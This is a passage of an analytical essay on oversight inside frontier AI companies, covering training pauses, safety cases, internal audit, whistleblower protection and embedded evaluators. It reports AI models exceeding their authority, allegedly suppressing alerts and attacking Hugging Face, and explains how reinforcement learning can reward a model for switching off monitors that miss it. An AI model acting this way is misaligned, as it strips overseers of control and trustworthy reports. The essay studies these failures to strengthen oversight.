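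Whoever is on call can pause a single run in minutes, and should be able to do so without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause does little harm. Halting most of a company's research is far more disruptive, so its leaders probably have to make that decision. OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research teams together for the most serious alerts. It has published much less about who can end a pause, although the restart on 7 July came only days before the attack. If research managers can restart work by themselves, they may quickly reverse a safety specialist's decision to stop it.

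Anthropic has also stopped part of its training. It disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks and had halted outside hacking tests. Other training could continue. A company will probably act sooner if it can switch off one group of tasks without halting the whole run.

### A safety case before training continues

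If a run is stopped only after an alert, the dangerous activity may already have begun. In its September proposal, OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and hopes that this will eventually amount to a safety case. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, whereas OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to training.

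A developer would have to show that the training doesn't reward bad behaviour, that the model can't get out of its environment, and that somebody would notice if it tried. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed measures. Staff and AI agents would check the training data. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they must stop. They would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. A serious alert would automatically pause the affected run, before anyone had looked at the alert.

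As thezvi summarises the proposal, staff would also imagine in advance how the run might go wrong and write down their dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give approval. If each of them has to agree, the head of safety has a veto. But the other two are responsible for the research, and at OpenAI the head of safety reports to a research executive. Thezvi would like many more veto points, including the board and some technical staff, so that approval doesn't depend on a single level of management.

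In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that assessments by four outside organisations would complement these cases. OpenAI has not said that any of the four must approve a safety case.

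A safety case can fail to stop a dangerous activity from going ahead. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which a consultancy had reviewed and the Ministry of Defence had accepted. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. Those involved had treated the document as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. A research lead who has completed many training runs without an accident could easily treat a safety case the same way.

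A safety case makes developers collect evidence that an overseer would otherwise have to find, which raises *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model. The benefit depends on whether work stops when the evidence is missing. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He would allow training only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone outside the company. A company that doesn't know how to contain its model would then have to wait, whereas the approach he attributes to OpenAI lets it continue as long as it has done its best.

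### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once had a default closer to Heelan's. From 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities, but the 2023 version allowed it to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In version 2, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic removed the pledge to pause in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

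Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors raced ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could hardly meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself.

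Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without a single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold had provided such a moment. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own view of its lead. If three companies are within a few months of each other and each promises to pause only when well ahead, none of them has to pause.

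In Anthropic's defence, a pledge offers little protection if the company would abandon it the first time it became hard to keep, and announcing the change was better than quietly concluding that each new model fell below the threshold. Anthropic later paused risky training environments, which shows that it can still stop work without a general pledge, but that pause affected only part of its training. Stopping work on a whole frontier model while a rival continued would be much harder, and the new policy leaves that decision to the company's judgement at the time.

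OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements for releases if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI kept the requirement that slowed Astra this time, perhaps because it expected to meet it within weeks. Companies could also set more useful conditions on restraint. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, hold back its next one until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He did not ask for a public commitment, because of legal concerns about competitors coordinating.

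### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

There is better data from banks on whether giving risk specialists more power helps. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) used data from 1995 to 2010 to rate the strength and independence of the risk function at more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

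During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits and share returns, and lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. After adjusting for other differences between banks, they also found that, over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

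The index is a closer measure of real authority than a job title. A bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy a regulator, but it is less likely to pay that officer almost as much as the chief executive if it intends to ignore their advice. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

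Neither study is an experiment. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the officer's power might have made little difference. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they can't rule it out. Their index also combines rank, pay and committee work, so it can't show whether a veto adds anything beyond good advice from a senior person.

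The comparison with AI companies has further limits. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss from a bad loan, but the July attack harmed another company, Hugging Face, so the tail risk of an AI company's shares may be a poor measure of the danger to others. Bank risk officers also have decades of data on defaults and can express most dangers in dollars, while the head of safety at an AI company has to judge how much deception in a test is too much, with few past cases as a guide. I expect real authority to matter at least as much at AI companies, but the bank data can't establish this.

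### Overcautious or bypassed?

People usually object to vetoes because their holders refuse too often. Suppose a company loses 1 unit by delaying a sound release, and releasing a harmful model does 20 units of damage. Stopping a release is worthwhile if the chance that the model is harmful is above 1/21, or about 5%. A reviewer who takes the full blame for harm but feels only a quarter of the loss from delay will stop it at about 1.2%. A product manager who feels all of that loss but only a tenth of the damage will go ahead unless the chance is above about 33%. Either of them would make bad decisions if given the final word, and which error is worse depends on how much harm a model can do.

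Drug regulation is the best-known example of the reviewer's error. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the United States began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. The argument has lasted for decades, partly because patients harmed by a drug are easier to identify than patients harmed by the lack of one.

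AI companies have shown little sign of overcaution so far. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after it was unable to rule out the Critical level, and restarted its largest run within six weeks of discovering the attack. A safety team with an absolute veto might behave differently, but no frontier company is known to have one.

Bypassing is easier to document. An xAI employee got around the review of Grok's instructions. Developers can also describe a large change as a small one, or move the work to a model that the restriction doesn't cover. Leaders can rewrite the rule before it applies. Models may also try to get around a check. *Path to Astra* describes an OpenAI test in which an automated reviewer has just refused a model's action. The model can stop, look for a safer way, retry something similar or exploit a weakness to get past the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried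 to get around the refusal. However, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor because it exceeded its authority, so good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

The two problems are connected, because people have more reason to bypass a reviewer who refuses too often or takes weeks to answer. A veto holder could be required to state what evidence would lead them to lift a refusal, and developers could have a right to a quick appeal while the work stays stopped. An executive who overrules the refusal would sign a written explanation for the board. The company could still take a risk that its safety staff oppose, but it couldn't let the work continue while the decision was pending.

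## Who checks inside the company that oversight works?

A rule that an executive must explain in writing why they overruled a refusal does little good if nobody checks that the explanations exist. Reviewers look at training tasks, alerts and releases, and an internal auditor checks the reviewers' work. Internal audit is the third line of the Three Lines Model. If company policy gives staff 30 minutes to answer a serious alert, the auditor picks some alerts and checks whether staff answered in time. The auditor reports the result to the board of directors, and the managers concerned can comment on the report but can't stop it.

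### Schuett's case for internal audit

Directors mostly learn about risk from executives, who may have reasons to play it down. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, gives the example of a head of research whose career would benefit from releasing a new model. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, tells the board how far it can trust that report, which may rest on a flawed method. Schuett also expects auditors to find weak practices before anyone gets hurt. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build AGI should have an internal audit team. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already had one in 2023, but he found no public sign of one at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind itself.

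He concedes that an audit team costs money, takes up senior researchers' time and can delay a release. It also achieves nothing if its members can't recognise a bad practice or are unwilling to report it. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, but he doesn't claim those benefits for AI companies. He also doubts that anyone has all the qualities the job needs, since few people know both auditing and frontier models. He regards audit as one of several layers of defence.

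The California lawsuit suggests that an auditor could be useful even without rare expertise. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. An auditor could have asked for evidence before the company made any such claim.

### Four design choices

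A company that wants an audit team has to decide what the team examines, who staffs it, how often it re-examines a subject and what it may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the options.

An audit can examine the model, the systems around it or the way people make decisions. A model-level audit might test whether the company's hacking evaluations reveal what the model can really do. This examines the danger most directly, but it needs scarce specialists and its findings go out of date fastest. A system-level audit tests whether access controls, logs, monitors and incident response work in daily use. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills for this, though they can't tell how dangerous the model is. A governance-level audit examines who made decisions, what information they had and whether they had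 the authority. It is the cheapest, but it may find good paperwork even when the controls are failing. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures before 2017, when attackers got in through a known flaw it hadn't patched. The failures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 call for a system-level audit first, with a governance part on who approved the restart of 7 July.

In-house auditors know the company and can see secrets without taking them outside, but critics will say that the company is checking itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive material and may go easy on a client that buys its consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which the chief audit executive is an employee who brings in outside specialists. The executive can keep the most sensitive evidence from the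 specialists, but has to make clear who is responsible for each finding. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it began with an outside firm in 2018 and moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Schuett suggests starting with two auditors and a head. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 days for an audit of hacking evaluations and 80 for one of incident response. If these are one person's working days, two auditors who each work 220 days could finish four or five such audits in a year. That is very few for a company with hundreds of training tasks and thousands of agents, so a small team would need outside help or narrower audits.

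Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Frontier developers have released a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit may describe arrangements that are three models old. A company can also order a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board about six and a half weeks before the attack, so even a rapid review ordered that day might have finished too late. Software that tests controls continuously would be faster and suits simple questions, such as whether every running agent has a monitor, but somebody has to audit that software too.

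Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence an auditor might need into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural information shows how a control is supposed to work. Operational information, including interviews and incident records, shows what people do in practice. Technical information includes logs, test results and the model's parameters. An auditor can judge only a rule's design without operational information, and can say almost nothing about the model without technical information. But each additional person who can see the parameters might leak them. A company can reduce this risk with secure rooms and temporary access. If it still refuses access, the auditor should tell the board what they couldn't check as a result.

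### A worked audit

Suppose a company requires monitors to cover every internal deployment. It also requires staff to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and a named person must close the case. An auditor wants to know whether staff followed both rules from July to September.

The auditor should start from records that other departments keep for their own purposes, such as which processors each project used and which agents received login credentials. The monitoring team's list of deployments won't include any that the team has never heard of. Software can compare the complete lists, so the auditor doesn't need to take a sample. Suppose the other departments' records show 400 deployments, and the monitor's log contains 388 of them. The auditor might find that seven of the missing 12 never ran a model and that five ran without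 a monitor, including one that ran for nine days with internet access.

An entry in the log doesn't prove that the monitor was working. The auditor therefore picks 40 of the 388 deployments at random and, in each, has an engineer carry out a harmless action that should raise a flag. Schuett proposes much the same test for company policies, which is to ask an engineer to break one and see whether anybody notices. The log should come from storage that the agents can't edit, because OpenAI's agents could allegedly suppress alerts.

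For the second rule, suppose there were 240 serious alerts. The auditor draws 60 at random and follows each from the first page to the final decision.

| Question | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the monitors cover every deployment? | Processor records and credentials, compared with the monitor's log | A model ran for days and has no entry in the log |
| Did the monitors work? | Harmless planted actions | No flag, or a flag that nobody received |
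| Did staff respond in time? | Times of the alert, the page, the reply and the pause | The agent was still running after an hour and nobody had shown the alert to be false |
| Did a named person close the case? | The closing entry and an interview with that person | Someone closed it from a shared account |
| Did the evidence support the decision? | Transcripts, which a specialist reads again | Staff called the alert false without reading what the agent wrote |

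Suppose 51 of the 60 cases are in order. Of the other nine, staff answered four late, closed three from a shared account and dismissed two without giving a reason. Nine failures in 60 is 15%, which suggests about 36 among all 240 alerts, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be between about 20 and 60.

An audit that checked only names and times would probably have passed OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the hacking test continue. To catch this kind of mistake, the auditor should read every case in which the activity continued after a serious alert, not just those in the sample. A specialist should judge each decision by what staff knew at the time, before learning how the case ended. The auditor also needs to check a sample of the alerts that staff graded as minor, because staff could meet a deadline for serious alerts by grading some of them as minor.

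For each finding, the report to the board then gives the consequences, a remedy, the managers' reply, and the person who must carry out the remedy by a certain date. In Gomez and colleagues' example, a company had deleted parts of its incident logs on the usual schedule before investigators could read them. The auditor later returns to check that the fix is in place.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in September 2026, according to his office, that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised container in the past year. An audit could give Anthropic's directors a count of the known cases and some idea of how many the monitors might have missed, even if the company chose not to publish the findings.

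### What a board needs

Directors need some technical knowledge to interpret such a report. Five unmonitored deployments out of 400 may sound like a small lapse to a director who doesn't see why the one with internet access matters more than the other four together. A committee that meets every quarter may not read about a gap from July until November, so the chief audit executive should be able to call the chair between meetings. The board should also appoint that executive and set their pay, because an auditor whose job and pay depend on the chief executive has the same problem as the reviewers.

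Directors also need information that hasn't passed through the executives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the letter says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, at least some executives knew about the weakness and accepted it, which fits California's account of the summer better than OpenAI's. Directors who hear only from those executives may never learn of such a warning.

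Sometimes a warning reaches the board and little seems to follow. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* recounts that five people told reporters OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. One concern was that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. A director can't easily tell whether a worried engineer or a confident executive is right, but an auditor could test the claim about access by picking 50 employees and checking which projects each of them can open.

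### Borrowing protections from independent agencies

People who bring a board bad news may lose their jobs for it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests copying the protections that American law gives bodies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on the securities it holds. These protections limit the power of a president who wants an economic boom before an election to influence the Fed.

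OpenAI's board relies on the Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness team to learn how risky a model is, but the chief executive chooses the group's members. Caputo proposes that the board ratify these appointments, protect members of both bodies from removal, and fund them with money set aside in advance. The group and the team would report directly to the board. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise bring people the benefits of AI, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

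One objection is that whoever grants a protection can take it away. OpenAI's history supports this. In November 2023 its board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but within days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Today the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of the business at any time, so directors who protect a safety team may not stay long enough to keep protecting it. The government model has the same weakness. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will, although Congress had restricted such dismissals.

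A rule against removing individuals can also fail to cover the more likely threat, which is that the company dissolves their team. OpenAI denies having disbanded the Preparedness team, but if a company does dissolve a team and moves everyone to other posts, the rule doesn't apply because nobody has lost a job. Caputo's proposal would need to add that only the board can abolish the team or transfer its duties.

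The objection is about a determined board, but reviewers more often have to worry about a manager. A research executive who wanted to remove a troublesome reviewer would have to state a cause, show the evidence to directors and wait for a vote. Most people won't go to that trouble out of irritation or over a missed launch date. Directors could still abolish the whole arrangement, but if the company's rules required public notice and a waiting period first, employees and regulators would have time to object.

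### Employees who report a problem

Auditors only see what they choose to sample, so people who work with a model every day may notice something that nobody thought to look for. Schuett suggests that they could take such concerns to the internal audit team. The team doesn't answer to their managers, and because it is part of the company, a worried engineer can show it confidential material without taking anything outside. Auditors don't usually have this role, and staff would have to believe that the team can protect them.

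California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) gives some of these employees legal protection. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague responsible for investigating or correcting the problem. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

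Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, they must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going. At least once a quarter, they must pass the reports to officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds training tasks may not be covered. (California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports of illegal conduct.) The threshold for protection is also high. Someone who noticed the agents' message board in May would have struggled to show a specific danger of mass casualties. Independent safety organisations such as METR aren't on the list of protected recipients.

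Companies had their own reporting channels before the law. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Since that officer was also the chief science officer, a complaint about research would have gone to someone who helped run it. OpenAI had a new safety hotline by August 2024. According to CapEdge, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the company that month how staff were using the hotline and what happened to their reports. Those are also the right questions for an auditor, because a hotline with no calls can mean either that there are no problems to report or that nobody trusts it.

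OpenAI's staff had some reason to distrust the company. Until May 2024, its standard exit papers included a clause against criticising it. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that it was removing such clauses and had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that in June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for better protection.

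OpenAI had dismissed two researchers that April for alleged leaking, including Leopold Aschenbrenner (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). By Aschenbrenner's account, he had sent the board a memo about poor security, and the company told him that it would not have dismissed him without the memo (summarised in thezvi, *OpenAI #8*). This is only his side, but if it is true, employees risked dismissal even for raising concerns with the company's own directors.

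### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings about a week later.

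OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which refers to a breach beyond what the three had described in their open letter and denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI hasn't published the details.

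The three fired researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared with him. Wang said OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being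 the source of the leak.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established what the three shared, if anything, or whether sharing it broke a rule that the company applied to everyone. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use wasn't the only reason for its decision. Employment law and privacy may well limit what the company can say in public, but they don't explain why the three, by their own account, never received a written reason. They may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them because they were critics. SB 53 would help them only if they could show that a protected report contributed to the decision. Messages to Greenblatt or METR wouldn't count as protected reports, but warnings to their own managers might.

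The firings affect colleagues whichever side is right. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. An auditor who interviews those people about a missed alert will learn less from them. The open letter asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls those rules a key early test. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but it could have said so whether or not it intended to follow them.

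OpenAI's directors could resolve part of the dispute without publishing anything confidential. They could ask someone who reports to the board, rather than to research or security, to read the investigation file and compare these cases with how the company treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened an email meant for someone else.

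## Can outside evaluators working inside the company make oversight independent?

An employee who criticises a company's safety work depends on that company for a salary and for access to its models. An embedded evaluator has a different employer, so the company can't fire them or block their promotion. But the company can still decide what the evaluator sees, which staff they meet and how long they stay.

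### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. He committed Anthropic to taking that step on its own. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

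Anthropic took about a month to announce its terms, and OpenAI took two. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* attributes part of the delay to both companies seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. The size of a planned training run, for example, would interest both a competitor and an evaluator. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

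### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and can see roughly what its own risk assessment staff can see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. It worries about sharing these architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when a risk assessment needs them.

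Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

The first result under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

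Readers therefore know roughly where the redactions are but have to trust METR's account of what was removed. Trusting it is harder because METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted the material differently, but outsiders can't see it.

Other evaluators get less access from Anthropic, which is developing a system of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August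 risk report. Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish an unfavourable review, but says it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished.

Anthropic announced in September that it was arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to evaluate its models, try to make them misbehave, and assess whether they act as intended. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. It is unclear how much of this, if any, pays for evaluation.

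Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it would survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use Claude and help other companies adopt it. A report that Claude was unsafe would make those services harder to sell, so Accenture has a strong interest in a good result even if it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially.

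METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. According to Tom's Hardware, METR is funded by individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. The terms below come from OpenAI's announcement, the evaluators and press reports.

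| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; later, probably, a test of its monitors | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
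| Staff | Six | Not reported | Number not reported; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers, number not reported |
| Access | Code, data, scored attempts and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
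| Contact with employees | People OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | One report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

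Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can also take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the full report unredacted. The committee otherwise learns about the company mostly from executives, so this may be the most useful term in the agreement.

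The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, since one such model was behind most of the July attack. If Transluce found during its six weeks that another internal-only model was deceiving its users inside the company, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public.

Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research argued in July that developers already have good reasons to debug their own training and know their systems better than outsiders do, so outsiders are needed most for problems that a developer has little commercial reason to look for. By that reasoning, Goodfire's debugging may well improve OpenAI's models, but it does little to make oversight independent.

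### How an evaluator tests one safety claim

In Apollo's claim-based assessment, the developer states a safety claim, and the evaluator works out what evidence would support or refute it, then looks for that evidence. One of the four claims in the pilot is that training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to weaken the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under the developer's control.

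The evaluator would start with what went into training, including any examples the model learned to imitate, the tasks it practised and the graders that scored them. A task can accidentally reward subversion. For example, if a model has to make a program run faster and a monitor is using some of the same computer's processing power, switching off the monitor would improve the model's score.

Reading the task shows an evaluator that training could reward the model for switching off the monitor. The evaluator needs the model's attempts and their scores to find out whether this happened. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average. For example, in a group of 16 attempts, the model might switch off the monitor in four and score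 1 each time. If three of the other twelve attempts score 1 and nine score 0, the group's average is about 0.44. Those first four attempts each score about 0.56 above the average, so training makes switching off the monitor more likely.

If all 16 attempts had scored 1, none would have been above average, and the model would have learned nothing about monitors from the group. The subversive attempts score 1 in both cases, so an evaluator who sees only those attempts can't tell whether training reinforced them.

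The evaluator also needs to know what the developer did with attempts that its monitor flagged. If the developer discards them before the model learns from the group, training neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour. If it scores them 0, training discourages whatever the monitor caught. But if the monitor catches only three of the four, the group's average falls to 4/16, or 0.25, and the attempt it missed scores 0.75 above that average. Training then reinforces subversion that the monitor can't detect. For this reason Apollo Research wants evaluators to know details that developers regard as valuable secrets, such as the size of each group and how a developer treats bad attempts.

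The evaluator can use saved checkpoints to find when a tendency appeared. If one checkpoint rarely tampers with monitors and the next often does, the evaluator can focus on the training in between, which also limits how much data the developer has to reveal. Finally, the evaluator can check the records of how staff responded to warning signs during the run, because a set of attempts without such signs could also mean that staff kept adding training data until the signs disappeared.

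A single task that reliably rewarded subversion would refute the claim, but confirming it is much harder because the reward could be hidden in any one of hundreds of tasks or spread thinly over many. At best, Apollo can report that it searched certain records in a certain way and found nothing. UA.News reports that OpenAI limits the search to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information because of technical difficulties, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess.

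Some of the worry about leaking secrets has a practical solution. Apollo Research says that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so an evaluator can study it on the developer's machines, with limits on how much anyone can copy out. A few sentences about a model's architecture are more dangerous, because an evaluator can remember them. Apollo also describes a method where the evaluator writes instructions for an AI grader, and the developer runs the grader on its data and returns only the scores. Evaluators would still need some raw data to refine the instructions, and they would have to trust the developer to run the grader on all the data.

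### Six days at OpenAI

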